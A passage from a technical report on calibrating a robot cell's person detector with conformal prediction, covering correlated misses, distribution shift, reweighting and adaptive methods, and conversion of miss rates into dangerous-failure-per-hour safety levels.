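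The engineer can use this argument by calibrating on one random frame from each of 999 encounters. If every visitor stays for 500 frames, a 5% budget limits the expected number of missed frames for a new visitor to at most 25, because expected values add up even when the misses are dependent. This limit still allows the detector to miss one visitor in 20 for the entire encounter.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that failures may be correlated, but argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision. They concede that it matters more to a company with a large fleet, because many warnings could fail at once. The robot cell is more like the fleet, because each visitor depends on hundreds of related detections.

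They also claim to have shown empirically that failures are not highly correlated in real driving. Their evidence is the variation in the miss rate between the random splits of the Lyft recordings described earlier. The standard deviation was between 3.1 and 4.9 percentage points at the error settings they tried. They conclude that users need not worry much about correlated failures, as long as the test samples are not highly correlated.

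The experiment could not have detected correlation between trajectories from the same scene, because the data contained only one trajectory per scene. Shuffling the cases also largely determines the result in advance. If no two scores are equal, the variation between random splits depends only on the error setting and on how many dangerous cases fall on each side, so it would have been the same even if every trajectory within a scene failed together. A test for this correlation would hold out whole scenes, apply the warning system to all the trajectories in each, and check whether the failures are concentrated in a few scenes. The equivalent test for the cell would count misses separately for each held-out encounter.

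### One camera over many years

The argument from separate scenes requires many scenes, but a camera fixed to one ceiling sees only one. A supplier could calibrate on one image from each of several hundred cells. The guarantee would then apply to a cell chosen at random from the same population. If a pillar or a bright window makes the detector miss most people in one cell, the workers there face that miss rate every day, even though the average miss rate over all cells can still be within the guaranteed limit.

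*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) makes the same distinction for patients whom a hospital measures repeatedly. Cross-sectional validity means that a prediction at a given time is right for a large enough share of patients. Longitudinal validity means that, for almost every individual patient, predictions eventually have the required probability of being right given that patient's history. Conformal prediction can provide cross-sectional validity if the patients are exchangeable. Lin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, a method can guarantee longitudinal validity for continuous measurements only if its intervals are infinitely wide. In the cell, the equivalent would again be an arm that hardly ever moves.

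Calibrating in the cell avoids the differences between sites, but the encounters then have to be exchangeable over the years of operation. The same people keep coming back, so their encounters are not independent. If 200 encounters come from only five workers, a guarantee for a sixth worker has a sample size of five and cannot put the miss rate below 1/6, or 17%. This is less of a problem for the regular workers, because the calibration set already contains them. According to *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), Dunn and colleagues studied both prediction for a new group and prediction of the next observation from a known group.

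Encounters on the same day also share the lighting, the position of the cartons and the dirt on the lens. If this gives their losses a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the design-effect formula implies that 200 encounters recorded over five days are equivalent to about 68 independent ones, while 200 spread evenly over fifty days are equivalent to about 174. Accounting for slower influences, such as the seasons, would require several years of recordings, which are not available when a new cell goes into service.

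## What changed conditions do to the miss rate

Even thousands of independent encounters represent only the months in which the engineer recorded them. While the cell remains in use, the lamps age, the company buys new overalls and the supplier improves the detector. The theorem no longer applies after such a distribution shift. The miss rate may rise sharply, stay about the same, or fall, for instance when brighter lamps replace old ones.

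### What can change in a robot cell

Kurzidem and colleagues listed the conditions in which their detector has to work, which safety engineers call its operational design domain. The list covers the surroundings (light levels, particles in the air, temperature), everything that moves (people, vehicles, carried objects) and the layout of the hall, including shadows and places where a person can be hidden. Any of these can change after calibration. A change can affect the images themselves, how often each kind of image occurs, or the score the detector gives an image.

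| Change in the cell | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Dimmer or brighter light | Images |
| Dust on the lens | Images |
| A moved camera | Images |
| New racking | Images, and frequencies if people take other routes |
| Protective clothing | Images if the calibration set has none, otherwise frequencies |
| Unusual postures | Images if the calibration set has none, otherwise frequencies |
| New staff | Frequencies of body sizes, habits and clothing |
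| Detector update | Relation between image and score |

Dust on the lens blurs everyone in view, and a knock to the bracket changes the angle from which the camera records people. If the calibration set contains no similar images, its scores don't show how the detector will respond, and the engineer needs new labelled images to measure the miss rate.

The miss rate can rise just as much when the images are all of familiar kinds but their proportions change. In the earlier example, 50 of 999 people were crouching, and the detector missed 49 of them. If a new machine needs attention at floor level and the share of crouching people rises from 5% to 20%, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to nearly 20%, even though the miss rate for each posture stays the same.

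*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* reports that one detector, with a 5% target, missed 0.4% of the images that showed both fire and smoke, 4.6% of those with only fire and 8.2% of those with only smoke. A camera that usually films fires in their early, smoky stage would therefore have a miss rate of about 8%. If only the frequencies of these categories change, the overall miss rate can't exceed the highest category rate, so an engineer who knows the rate for each category also knows the upper limit.

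A detector update changes the scores while the hall and the people stay the same. The two detectors in the fire study needed thresholds of 0.277 and 0.420 for a 5% target, although their box accuracy was similar on a standard measure (0.746 and 0.771 out of 1). If a supplier replaced the second detector with the first and left the threshold at 0.420, the miss rate would be between about 5% and 17%. This is the easiest change to repair. The engineer only has to run the new detector on the old labelled images and recalculate the threshold, provided that the supplier did not train the new version on those images.

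### A limit on the increase

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for arbitrary shifts that uses the total-variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no images in common. If 5% of the frames in use come from a condition that never occurred during calibration, and the other 95% follow the calibration distribution, the distance is 0.05.

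The published bound on the expected loss is alpha plus B times a sum of distances, one for each calibration image, where B is the largest possible loss. With 999 images and a distance of 0.05 for each, the sum is about 50, so the bound is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. The sum is so large because the proof replaces all 999 calibration images with images from the new distribution, and each replacement adds 0.05.

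Replacing only the new image gives a much better bound. Suppose the calibration images all come from one distribution and the new image is independent of them. Whatever threshold the calibration produces, the loss on an image is between 0 and B. A change in the image's distribution can raise the average of such a quantity by at most B times the distance. The expected loss was at most alpha under the old distribution, so under the new one

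expected loss ≤ alpha + B × total-variation distance.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) both give this form for split conformal prediction, and the same reasoning applies to conformal risk control.

Suppose the miss budget is 5%, every occupied frame shows one person, and 5% of these frames show someone in a fire protection suit that was absent from the calibration images. The detector misses 60% of the people in suits and 5% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is

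0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%,

which is within the bound of 10%. People in suits account for 39% of all the misses. If the detector missed every one of them, the overall rate would still be only 9.75%.

An engineer with a 5% budget might accept a bound of 10%. But with a budget of one in a million, the same distance gives a bound of 5.0001%, almost all of which comes from the distance. The true miss rate would also be far too high, because the people in suits alone contribute 3 percentage points, 30,000 times the budget, even if the detector never misses anyone else.

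The distance must be at most one in a million to keep the bound within twice that budget. A visitor in an unfamiliar suit who stays for 50 seconds adds 500 frames, so the cell could have only one such visit in every 500 million occupied frames. At the earlier figure of 720 occupied frames an hour, that is about 79 years of continuous operation.

Nobody could confirm from recordings that the total-variation distance is so small. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* describes estimating it as impractical without formulas for both distributions, and no such formula exists for factory images. Even for one named condition, such as a particular suit, the engineer would need about three million independent frames without it to be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than one in a million frames. That test would not cover conditions nobody had thought of.

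The total-variation distance can also be large when a change is harmless. Moving the camera by a millimetre alters nearly every pixel and may bring the distance close to 1, even though the detector's scores hardly change. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss of validity with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance instead. For a detector, this is the largest change, at any threshold, in the share of people who score below it. If a supplier moves the detector to a chip that rounds its scores to two decimal places, the total-variation distance between the old and new scores can be 1, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.005 if the old scores were spread evenly.

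But measuring this distance requires the scores of people in the new conditions, including those the detector misses, so someone has to label new images. With 1,000 independent images, a standard formula estimates the distance to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. An engineer who has these images would do better to recalibrate on them.

### Measurements in factories, in fog and at night

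Factory measurements are scarce. Kurzidem and colleagues tested a detector on 2,520 frames from their robot cell, and it missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people, or 25%. They had deliberately included hard cases, such as people who were hidden or covered from head to foot. They don't give a separate rate for ordinary scenes, so the effect of the hard cases is unknown. *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021), an older industrial case study, found that detectors using 3D lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, did noticeably worse when their training data came from elsewhere. Retraining on data from the industrial site reduced the gap, but the guarantee does not depend on the training data.

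The most direct evidence on calibrated thresholds comes from road traffic. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, from November 2026, used a detector trained on everyday photographs without changing its weights. The loss was the fraction of objects in an image without a matching box, and the limit on it was set at 20%. The objects were mostly vehicles, two-wheelers and people, but the study doesn't report separate figures for people.

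The DAWN image set shows traffic in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. The study split the images at random 200 times into a calibration half and a test half, keeping near-copies in the same half. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog and exceeded the allowed miss rate there in 98% of the splits. When each condition had its own threshold, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of the objects in each condition and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

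The single threshold was calibrated on images that included fog, so the shift was in how often fog appeared. Fog makes up 256 of the 889 DAWN images that the study lists, or 29%, but a car in a fog bank encounters only fog. The total-variation distance between the mixed images and pure fog is about 0.71, so the bound would allow a loss of up to 91%. The measured loss exceeded the budget by 5 percentage points.

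The study also tested darkness, which changes the images themselves, using BDD100K, a larger collection of driving images. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of the objects at night, depending on the weather. Almost any night image can be distinguished from a daytime one, so the distance between the two sets of images is close to 1 and the bound gives no information.

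Calibrating separately at night brought the losses back within 20%, but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. This is partly because the detector never finds 11% to 18% of objects, which leaves little room under a 20% limit. In the robot cell, false alarms at a similar rate would keep the arm permanently stopped. The cell's rate would probably be lower, because it has fewer objects and a simpler background than a street at night, but nobody can tell by how much without testing it.

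Using a separate threshold for each weather condition changes the balance between misses and false alarms but does not change the detector's ability to tell people from background. The study also compared thresholds by a weighted total of errors, counting each miss as a fixed number of false alarms. Separate thresholds gave totals between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold, which is practically no gain, so they are worth having only if the miss budget is a firm requirement.

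Switching between thresholds automatically is also difficult. In the study, weather estimators that used only the camera image could not isolate fog. In the robot cell, dust builds up on the lens gradually, so there is no obvious moment to switch.

Such shifts may cause mostly misses. According to the review in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Oksuz and colleagues chose a detector's thresholds on images like those it was trained on, then tested it on a different driving collection. The detector missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of the boxes it returned were false. Factory operators might therefore not notice such a shift.

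### Small shifts and strict budgets

There are older but more systematic measurements for image classification. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated thresholds for several networks on half of the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With these thresholds, a network returned a set of classes for each image that was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They then applied the same thresholds to altered images and to new collections.

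The table gives the share of images for which the prediction set omitted the right class, using their simplest conformal method. ResNet-50 is a fairly small network, and ViT-B is a more accurate one. On unaltered images, the share was about 10% for both.

| Alteration | Network | Mildest level | Middle level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ResNet-50 | 12.9% | 16.0% | 24.4% |
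| Brightness | ViT-B | 12.3% | 13.7% | 17.8% |
| Motion blur | ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 46.7% | 75.5% |
| Motion blur | ViT-B | 14.8% | 25.3% | 45.8% |
| Contrast | ResNet-50 | 19.2% | 37.3% | 92.7% |
| Contrast | ViT-B | 14.7% | 19.9% | 72.0% |

Even the mildest alterations broke the 10% limit. The figures come from old networks on a different task, so they can't be applied directly to a person detector. Still, blur and reduced contrast did more damage than a change in brightness, which is relevant because a vibrating bracket blurs the image and haze or a dirty lens lowers its contrast. The better network lost less in every row, which suggests that improving the detector also makes its threshold less fragile.

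A shift can do harm without being visible. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of test photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible, yet ResNet-50's error rate rose from 10% to 19% on it. In a separate experiment with a limit of 1%, a network of the same type had an error rate of about 3% on ImageNet-V2. The error rate therefore nearly doubled at the looser limit and roughly tripled at the stricter one. Two limits are too few to establish a pattern, but a strict limit leaves only the hardest cases as errors, so a few more hard cases make a large relative difference. Limits far below 1% may therefore be exceeded by an even larger factor.

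### Calibrating again in the new conditions

Recalibrating on data from the new conditions restores the guarantee, as the theorem predicts. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. The guarantee held for new images from the same clinics but failed for two other clinics. It also failed when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportions of healthy and diseased tissue, a shift they say practitioners easily overlook. When they recalibrated on 1,000 images from the two other clinics, the guarantee held there too.

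Ries and colleagues applied a detector trained on BDD100K to CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They calibrated bounding-box margins that should contain at least 60% of the true boxes, and the margins contained 69% to 72%. They calibrated on a random 80% of the CODA predictions and tested on the remaining 20%, so the two parts were exchangeable. Only the detector was outside its usual conditions, which the theorem allows. They nevertheless describe this as a test under distribution shift and, in discussing its limits, as an illustration of what happens when exchangeability fails. The result supports recalibrating on site but gives no evidence that an old calibration remains valid after a shift. It also covers only objects the detector found, so it gives no evidence about misses.

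Recalibrating after every change would be a heavy burden for a factory, and some changes will turn out to be harmless. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) proposes a test of whether an old threshold can stay in use. The engineer collects labelled data in the new conditions and computes a confidence interval for the error rate there. The threshold passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

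They tried the test on lidar detectors for cars, with a limit on the share of false detections instead of misses. When they counted each frame as an independent example, some thresholds let through too many false detections after a move from near to distant cars, from clear weather to rain, or from one dataset and detector to another. Thresholds that stayed within the limit after a move also rejected most of the correct detections. In rain, a common measure of how well the detector's uncertainty separates correct from false detections did not get worse, so an engineer monitoring only that measure would have had no warning.

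However, the frames came from continuous recordings and were not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, no threshold failed, but neither dataset had enough recordings to show that any target was met. The company would have the same problem with the robot cell after introducing new suits. By the earlier calculation, confirming a 5% budget with 95% confidence would take at least 59 independent encounters with people wearing the new suits, with no miss in a random frame from each.

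## Methods that relax exchangeability, and what each needs

Recalibrating after a change works only once someone has labelled enough images from the new conditions. Several other methods offer some protection earlier or with fewer labels, but they rely on a different assumption, on information from the running cell, or on both.

| Method | Assumption in place of exchangeability | What the factory must supply |
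|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio weights | Only the frequencies of images change, and no new kind appears | How much more often each kind of image now occurs |
| Fixed weights | Heavily weighted images resemble the new one | Fresh labelled images |
| Robust budget | The shift stays within a stated size | A justified limit on the shift |
| Optimal transport | The true label's score lies between known extremes | Unlabelled images |
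| Adaptive conformal inference | None | Notice of every miss |
| Audited conformal prediction | New labelled images are exchangeable with the next one | A small labelled set after each shift |

### Weighting by a density ratio

When new floor-level work raised the share of crouching people from 5% to 20% in the earlier example, the calibration set already contained such people, only too few of them. The engineer can therefore count each one several times. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed this idea for conformal prediction, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to conformal risk control. The weight w(x) of an image x is a density ratio, meaning how many times more often x occurs in service than in calibration. For a new image x, the rule selects the highest threshold t for which

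(sum of w(xᵢ) × lossᵢ(t) + w(x) × B) / (sum of w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ alpha,

where the sums run over the calibration images and B is the largest possible loss.

In that example, the 50 crouching people had the lowest of the 999 scores. Each now gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each upright person gets a weight of 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The correct weight for a new image isn't known in advance, so the engineer uses 4 for every new image, the cautious choice. With a budget of 5%, the weighted rule allows 11 misses among the 50 crouching people, where the ordinary rule allowed 49. The detector then misses about 24% of crouching people and 4.7% of people overall, compared with nearly 20% overall at the old threshold.

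Weighting makes the result less stable, because a few images now have a large influence on it. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 678 images here instead of 999. Tibshirani and colleagues saw the same effect in 5,000 trials with measurements of aerofoil noise and an error limit of 10%. An artificial shift raised the average error rate of ordinary conformal prediction from 9.8% to 17.8%. Weighting with the true density ratio lowered it to 9.2%, but the rate varied more between trials than it had without the shift.

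The method assumes that the correct label for any given image stays the same. This is mostly safe for pictures of people, although the same view of stacked cartons may hide nobody in March and a worker in November. A more serious restriction is that every kind of image seen in use must have been possible during calibration. If workers start wearing a new fire suit after calibration, the engineer has no calibration images of it to weight more heavily.

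For changes it can name, such as a change in workers' postures, a factory could supply the weights by having someone watch a few hours of recent video and count postures, without drawing any boxes. For other changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish calibration images from recent unlabelled ones. If both samples are the same size and the classifier gives a probability p that an image is recent, the estimated likelihood ratio for that image is p/(1 − p).

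With a fixed camera, such a classifier could probably recognise November images by the position of a rack. An image with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 99. If the calibration weights sum to 999 and the budget is 5%, any new image with a weight above 53 stops the arm, whatever the detector returns, so a weight of 99 would stop it. The method would then fail safely, but it would keep the cell from doing any work.

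### Fixed weights and a penalty

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, choose the weights before seeing the data, for instance by favouring recent images. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, apply this to conformal risk control. With weights between 0 and 1, their rule selects the highest threshold t for which

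(sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ(t) + B) / (sum of wᵢ + 1) ≤ alpha.

For a loss between 0 and B, the expected loss on the new image is then at most

alpha + B × (sum of wᵢ × dᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ + 1).

Here dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the whole sequence of images and the same sequence with image i and the new image swapped. If the images are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the sequence's distribution, so the penalty is zero and the original guarantee holds. Barber and colleagues point out that density-ratio weighting lacks this property. Badly estimated weights can invalidate a guarantee that would have held without them.

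For independent images, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two images. Suppose conditions in the cell drift so that this distance grows by 0.0001 with each visitor, and the engineer has one labelled image from each of the last 999 visitors. With equal weights, the penalty can reach 10 percentage points. If each image instead has 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, the penalty is at most 2 points. But these weights sum to only about 99, so the correction for the new image rises from 0.1 to 1 point, and no budget below 1% is possible.

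The calculation assumes that someone has labelled an image of the latest visitor. If the newest label is 1,000 visitors old (about eight days at five visitors an hour), the penalty can grow by another 20 points, so the factory would have to keep labelling for as long as the cell runs. It would also have to know the rate of drift to state any bound, and Farinhas and colleagues concede that the true penalty is typically unknown.

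Simulations by Stocker and colleagues give mixed evidence for such weights. After a sudden jump in a time series, ordinary split conformal prediction covered the true value about 84% of the time, against a target of 90%. Two schemes that gave recent points more weight stayed near 90%, but a third that used only the latest 50 calibration points fell to 81%. According to the description of the setup, every calibration point dated from before the jump, so favoring recent points can't by itself explain why the first two schemes stayed near the target.

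### Budgets that allow for a stated shift

The engineer can also assume a limit on the size of any shift and tighten the miss-rate budget in advance. If the limit is a total-variation distance, the engineer subtracts it from the budget. The change in the share of crouching people has a total-variation distance of 0.15, which leaves nothing of a 5% budget.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, a family of measures based on the ratio between new and old probabilities. One of them, the chi-squared divergence, adds up the squared change in each category's probability divided by its old probability. For the crouching example it is 0.15²/0.05 + 0.15²/0.95 = 0.47. If the divergence is at most rho, a miss rate of p can rise to at most

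p + √(rho × p × (1 − p)).

To keep the miss rate within 5% after a shift of this size, the engineer has to calibrate for 0.44%. With 999 images, that allows 3 misses, compared with 11 under density-ratio weighting. The robust rule is stricter because it has to cover every shift of that size, including one that raises the share of exactly those people the detector misses. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises this approach for not distinguishing a change in the inputs from a change in how labels depend on them, and gains efficiency by treating the two separately.

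A robust budget needs no information while the cell is running, but someone has to justify the choice of rho. Cauchois and colleagues treat estimating the likely future shift as essential to their method, but a new cell has no past shifts to estimate it from. The chi-squared divergence is infinite if a suit appears that had zero probability during calibration.

A limit on how far individual scores can fall is easier to check. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves that if a shift moves each score by at most a fixed amount, moving the threshold by the same amount compensates for it. If dust on the lens never lowers a person's score by more than 0.05, the engineer can reduce the threshold from 0.277 to 0.227. A factory could test this by filming the same people through a clean cover and a dirty one. The result would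 apply only to dust, and one person whose score falls from 0.4 to zero would violate the assumption.

### Unlabelled images

The cell produces 36,000 unlabelled images an hour, so a method that needed nothing else would be attractive. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses such images to learn weights for the calibration set. It targets the change in the error rate caused by the shift, averaged over all budgets from 0 to 1. A Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, bounds this quantity from above.

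Computing the bound directly would require the true label of every new image. In classification, however, the network scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. These extremes give a looser bound that doesn't require the new images' labels, and the algorithm adjusts the calibration weights to minimize this bound.

This would help little with missed people. A detector does not score every place where a person might be, and someone it overlooks may have no box. The lowest possible score is therefore zero in every image, even one that seems to show an empty floor. The average over all budgets can also be small while the error at a budget of 5% is large.

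Box counts are similarly ambiguous. If the detector returns 10% fewer boxes this month, the boxes alone don't show whether fewer people came or the detector missed more of them.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data and correct the threshold after each outcome. They replace the fixed budget alpha in the calibration rule with a working level alphaₜ, which changes after each prediction:

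alphaₜ₊₁ = alphaₜ + gamma × (alpha − errₜ).

The error errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Gamma is a step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. With a budget of 5%, a miss lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points and a detection raises it by 0.025, so 19 detections cancel one miss. The table covers six visitors to the cell, using the 999 calibration scores and one prediction per visitor.

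| Visitor | Working level | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.000% | 50th-lowest score | Found |
| 2 | 5.025% | 50th-lowest | Missed |
| 3 | 4.550% | 45th-lowest | Found |
| 4 | 4.575% | 45th-lowest | Missed |
| 5 | 4.100% | 41st-lowest | Missed |
| 6 | 3.625% | 36th-lowest | |

Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data, the share of errors among the first T predictions differs from alpha by at most

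(max(alpha₁, 1 − alpha₁) + gamma) / (T × gamma).

The proof depends on the level staying between −gamma and 1 + gamma. When the level falls below zero, the arm stops for everyone, so nobody counts as missed and the level rises again. Misses beyond the budget lower the level, so its lower bound limits how many of them can occur.

With the cell's numbers, the bound is 191/T, so the error rate is certain to be within one percentage point of 5% only after 19,100 visitors. The bound is this loose mainly because it also covers error rates below 5%, where the method is too cautious. For error rates above 5%, the same proof gives a bound of (alpha₁ + gamma)/(T × gamma), or 11/T, so the number of misses can never exceed 5% of the visitors by more than 11.

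If a shift suddenly makes the detector miss everyone, 11 people walk through the zone beside a moving arm before the controller stops the arm for all visitors. A step size of 0.05 would reduce this to two, but a single miss would then cut the level from 5% to 0.25%, and false alarms would probably stop the arm much of the time. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that, in theory, the step size should match how much the ideal level varies over time, which an engineer would not know beforehand.

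The guarantee covers only the long-run frequency of misses. A controller that ignored the camera and stopped the arm for 19 of every 20 visitors would miss people just as often. The update also makes the detector slightly less cautious after every success, until it misses somebody again. The engineer can prevent this by capping the level at 5%. The limit of 11 excess misses still holds, because the cap can only lower the level.

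Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. For the four stocks they show, a fixed level produced long periods with too many errors, while the adaptive level kept the error rate close to the 10% target. They chose these four out of twelve because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve. A forecaster learns a stock's true volatility at the end of the trading day, so the error used to update the level is always available.

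### The missing error signal

The robot cell's controller never receives that information, because a miss leaves no trace. If the controller counted every visitor it detected as a success and had no record of the ones it missed, the recorded error would always be zero. Without a cap, the level would then rise from 5% to 30% after 1,000 detected visitors, and the detector would miss more and more people.

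*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the algorithm learns the true label only if its prediction set contains it. Missing feedback reveals an error in that problem because every item has a label, but in the cell it usually means that nobody was there.

**A second sensor** could supply the signal. If a light barrier at the entrance trips when no cart is due and the detector returns no box, the detector has probably missed someone. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* raises a general objection to such arrangements, which is that nobody would need a machine to read postcodes if a human supplied the correct one for every letter. Likewise, a sensor that immediately and reliably reported every missed person could stop the arm itself.

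A weaker sensor could still be useful. For example, a sensor might give too many false alarms to control the arm, but someone could check its log after each shift. If it catches 80% of the detector's misses, the adaptive update would hold the reported miss rate at 5%, but the true rate would be 6.25%. An engineer who knew the 80% figure could correct for this by setting the target for reported misses to 4%. That figure could change, though, because poor light or a stack of cartons may affect both the sensor and the detector.

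**Delayed labelling** of stored video needs no additional sensor. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse an update in which each error affects only the level used tau predictions later. This splits the predictions into tau sequences, each updated only by its own errors. If labelling takes a week and 840 people visit in that time, each of the 840 sequences can have 11 excess misses, or 9,240 in total. After a shift that made everyone invisible to the detector, the arm would take eleven weeks to start stopping for all visitors.

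Applying every correction to a single level as soon as the label arrives works better. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a guarantee for this kind of update, with constants that grow in proportion to the delay. For the cell, the same reasoning limits the excess to 808 misses, roughly the number of people who enter during the week before the first labels arrive. El Halabi and Brandt argue that the effect of a delay depends mainly on how long past errors remain informative. A label that arrives a week late helps correct errors caused by suits that stay in use for years, but not errors caused by an hour of low sun.

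**Random audits** reduce the labelling work. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that receives no feedback on its predictions. At each step it either makes a prediction or, at random, requests the true label. Over T steps, it requests labels on a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 1% when T is one million. Its expected share of correct predictions falls short of the chosen target by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. The algorithm makes no prediction when it requests a label, but a factory can label stored video while the detector keeps running.

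The choice of moments to audit, like the choice of calibration images, must not depend on what the detector returned. If people appear in 2% of frames, 1,000 random frames contain about 20 with a person, and at a miss rate of 5% only about one of those shows a miss. The light barrier could help by indicating when somebody may have entered. But if the auditor reviews one visit in 20 and the level changes only after audited visits, 11 recorded misses correspond to about 220 real ones.

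### Testing whether exchangeability still holds

The engineer can monitor the exchangeability assumption instead of adjusting the threshold. Barber and colleagues cite Vovk's sequential tests of exchangeability, which use conformal methods. The usual tool is a conformal test martingale, which resembles a gambler's capital. For each visitor, a program computes the share of earlier visitors with a lower score, breaking ties at random. If the visitors are exchangeable, these shares are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

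The gambler bets that they are not. Suppose the capital grows by 50% when a share is below 0.5 and falls by 50% otherwise. Under exchangeability, the expected capital stays constant, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 times the starting sum is at most 1%. If dust lowers the scores so that 80% of the shares are below 0.5, the capital typically reaches that level after about 25 visitors.

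Without labels, however, the program has scores only for people the detector found. A suit that completely hides its wearer from the detector adds no scores, so the capital does not change. The engineer could instead test a property of the whole image, such as brightness. That test would need no labels, but it would also react to changes that do not affect the miss rate.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, shows that such an alarm may be a poor guide to how much more often prediction sets will miss the right answer. The study calibrated on data from February to July 2020 and tested on later data from the COVID-19 pandemic, using eight classification tasks from a supply-chain dataset. Three standard shift measures detected a change in all eight tasks. The share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points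 in one task and by 77.1 in another. The rank correlation between the shift measures and the size of the drop was at most 0.19.

The eight tasks used tables of business records rather than images, and eight is a small sample. The result is still plausible for a camera, because a shift test measures how different the images are, not how the detector responds to them. Lee proposes a different warning sign, the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important feature. This share had a rank correlation with the drop of 0.83 for the main tree-based model but only 0.43 for a small neural network, so it is unlikely to help with a person detector. Patel and Jung instead measure the error rate on new images, which is a direct check but again requires labelling.

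### Audited conformal prediction

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, try to make better use of a small labelled set from the new conditions. They leave the original network unchanged and split the new examples into two parts. They use the first part to train an audit model, which predicts whether the network's answer to a given input is right, and the second to calibrate the combined system.

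In one version, the audit model's output corrects the network's probabilities before calibration. In another, it groups inputs by how reliable the network seems to be, and the calibration aims to meet the error limit in each group. Neither version requires knowing what kind of shift has occurred. The overall guarantee comes from calibrating on new examples, as in ordinary recalibration. The audit model allows more caution where the network is weak, instead of the same threshold everywhere.

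Zhou and colleagues developed the method for classification, but it could plausibly be adapted to the cell. An audit model that takes the whole image as input could learn that the detector often misses people when a tall stack of cartons stands near the arm, and the controller would then use a lower threshold. This could work even when the detector returns no box.

Training such a model would be difficult with the few labels a factory is likely to have. If 100 of 200 labelled encounters went to the audit model, they would contain only about five misses at a miss rate of 5%, which is very little to learn from. The other 100 could not support a budget below 1/101, or about 1%. The method also does not detect when a shift begins, so the engineer still has to notice the change before collecting the labels.

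## From missed frames to dangerous failures per hour

Suppose that recalibration, or one of the methods just described, keeps the guarantee valid, so that the detector misses at most 5% of the people in occupied frames. The cell's risk assessment instead limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. Converting the miss rate into an hourly failure rate requires several facts about the cell and an assumption about how misses depend on one another over time. That assumption can change the result by a factor of more than a billion.

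### What PFH measures

The abbreviation PFH comes from "probability of dangerous failure per hour", a phrase that IEC 61508 no longer uses, according to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on software reliability. The standard defines PFH as an average frequency over a given period, so an engineer who has a probability per frame or per visit must multiply it by the number of frames or visits in an hour before comparing it with a PFH limit.

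The table lists the performance levels of ISO 13849-1 next to the SILs of IEC 61508. Machine builders may choose between ISO 13849-1 and the SIL-based IEC 62061. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Machine Safety* that many of them know the ISO standard better because it is older.

| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | At the upper limit, one failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
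| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
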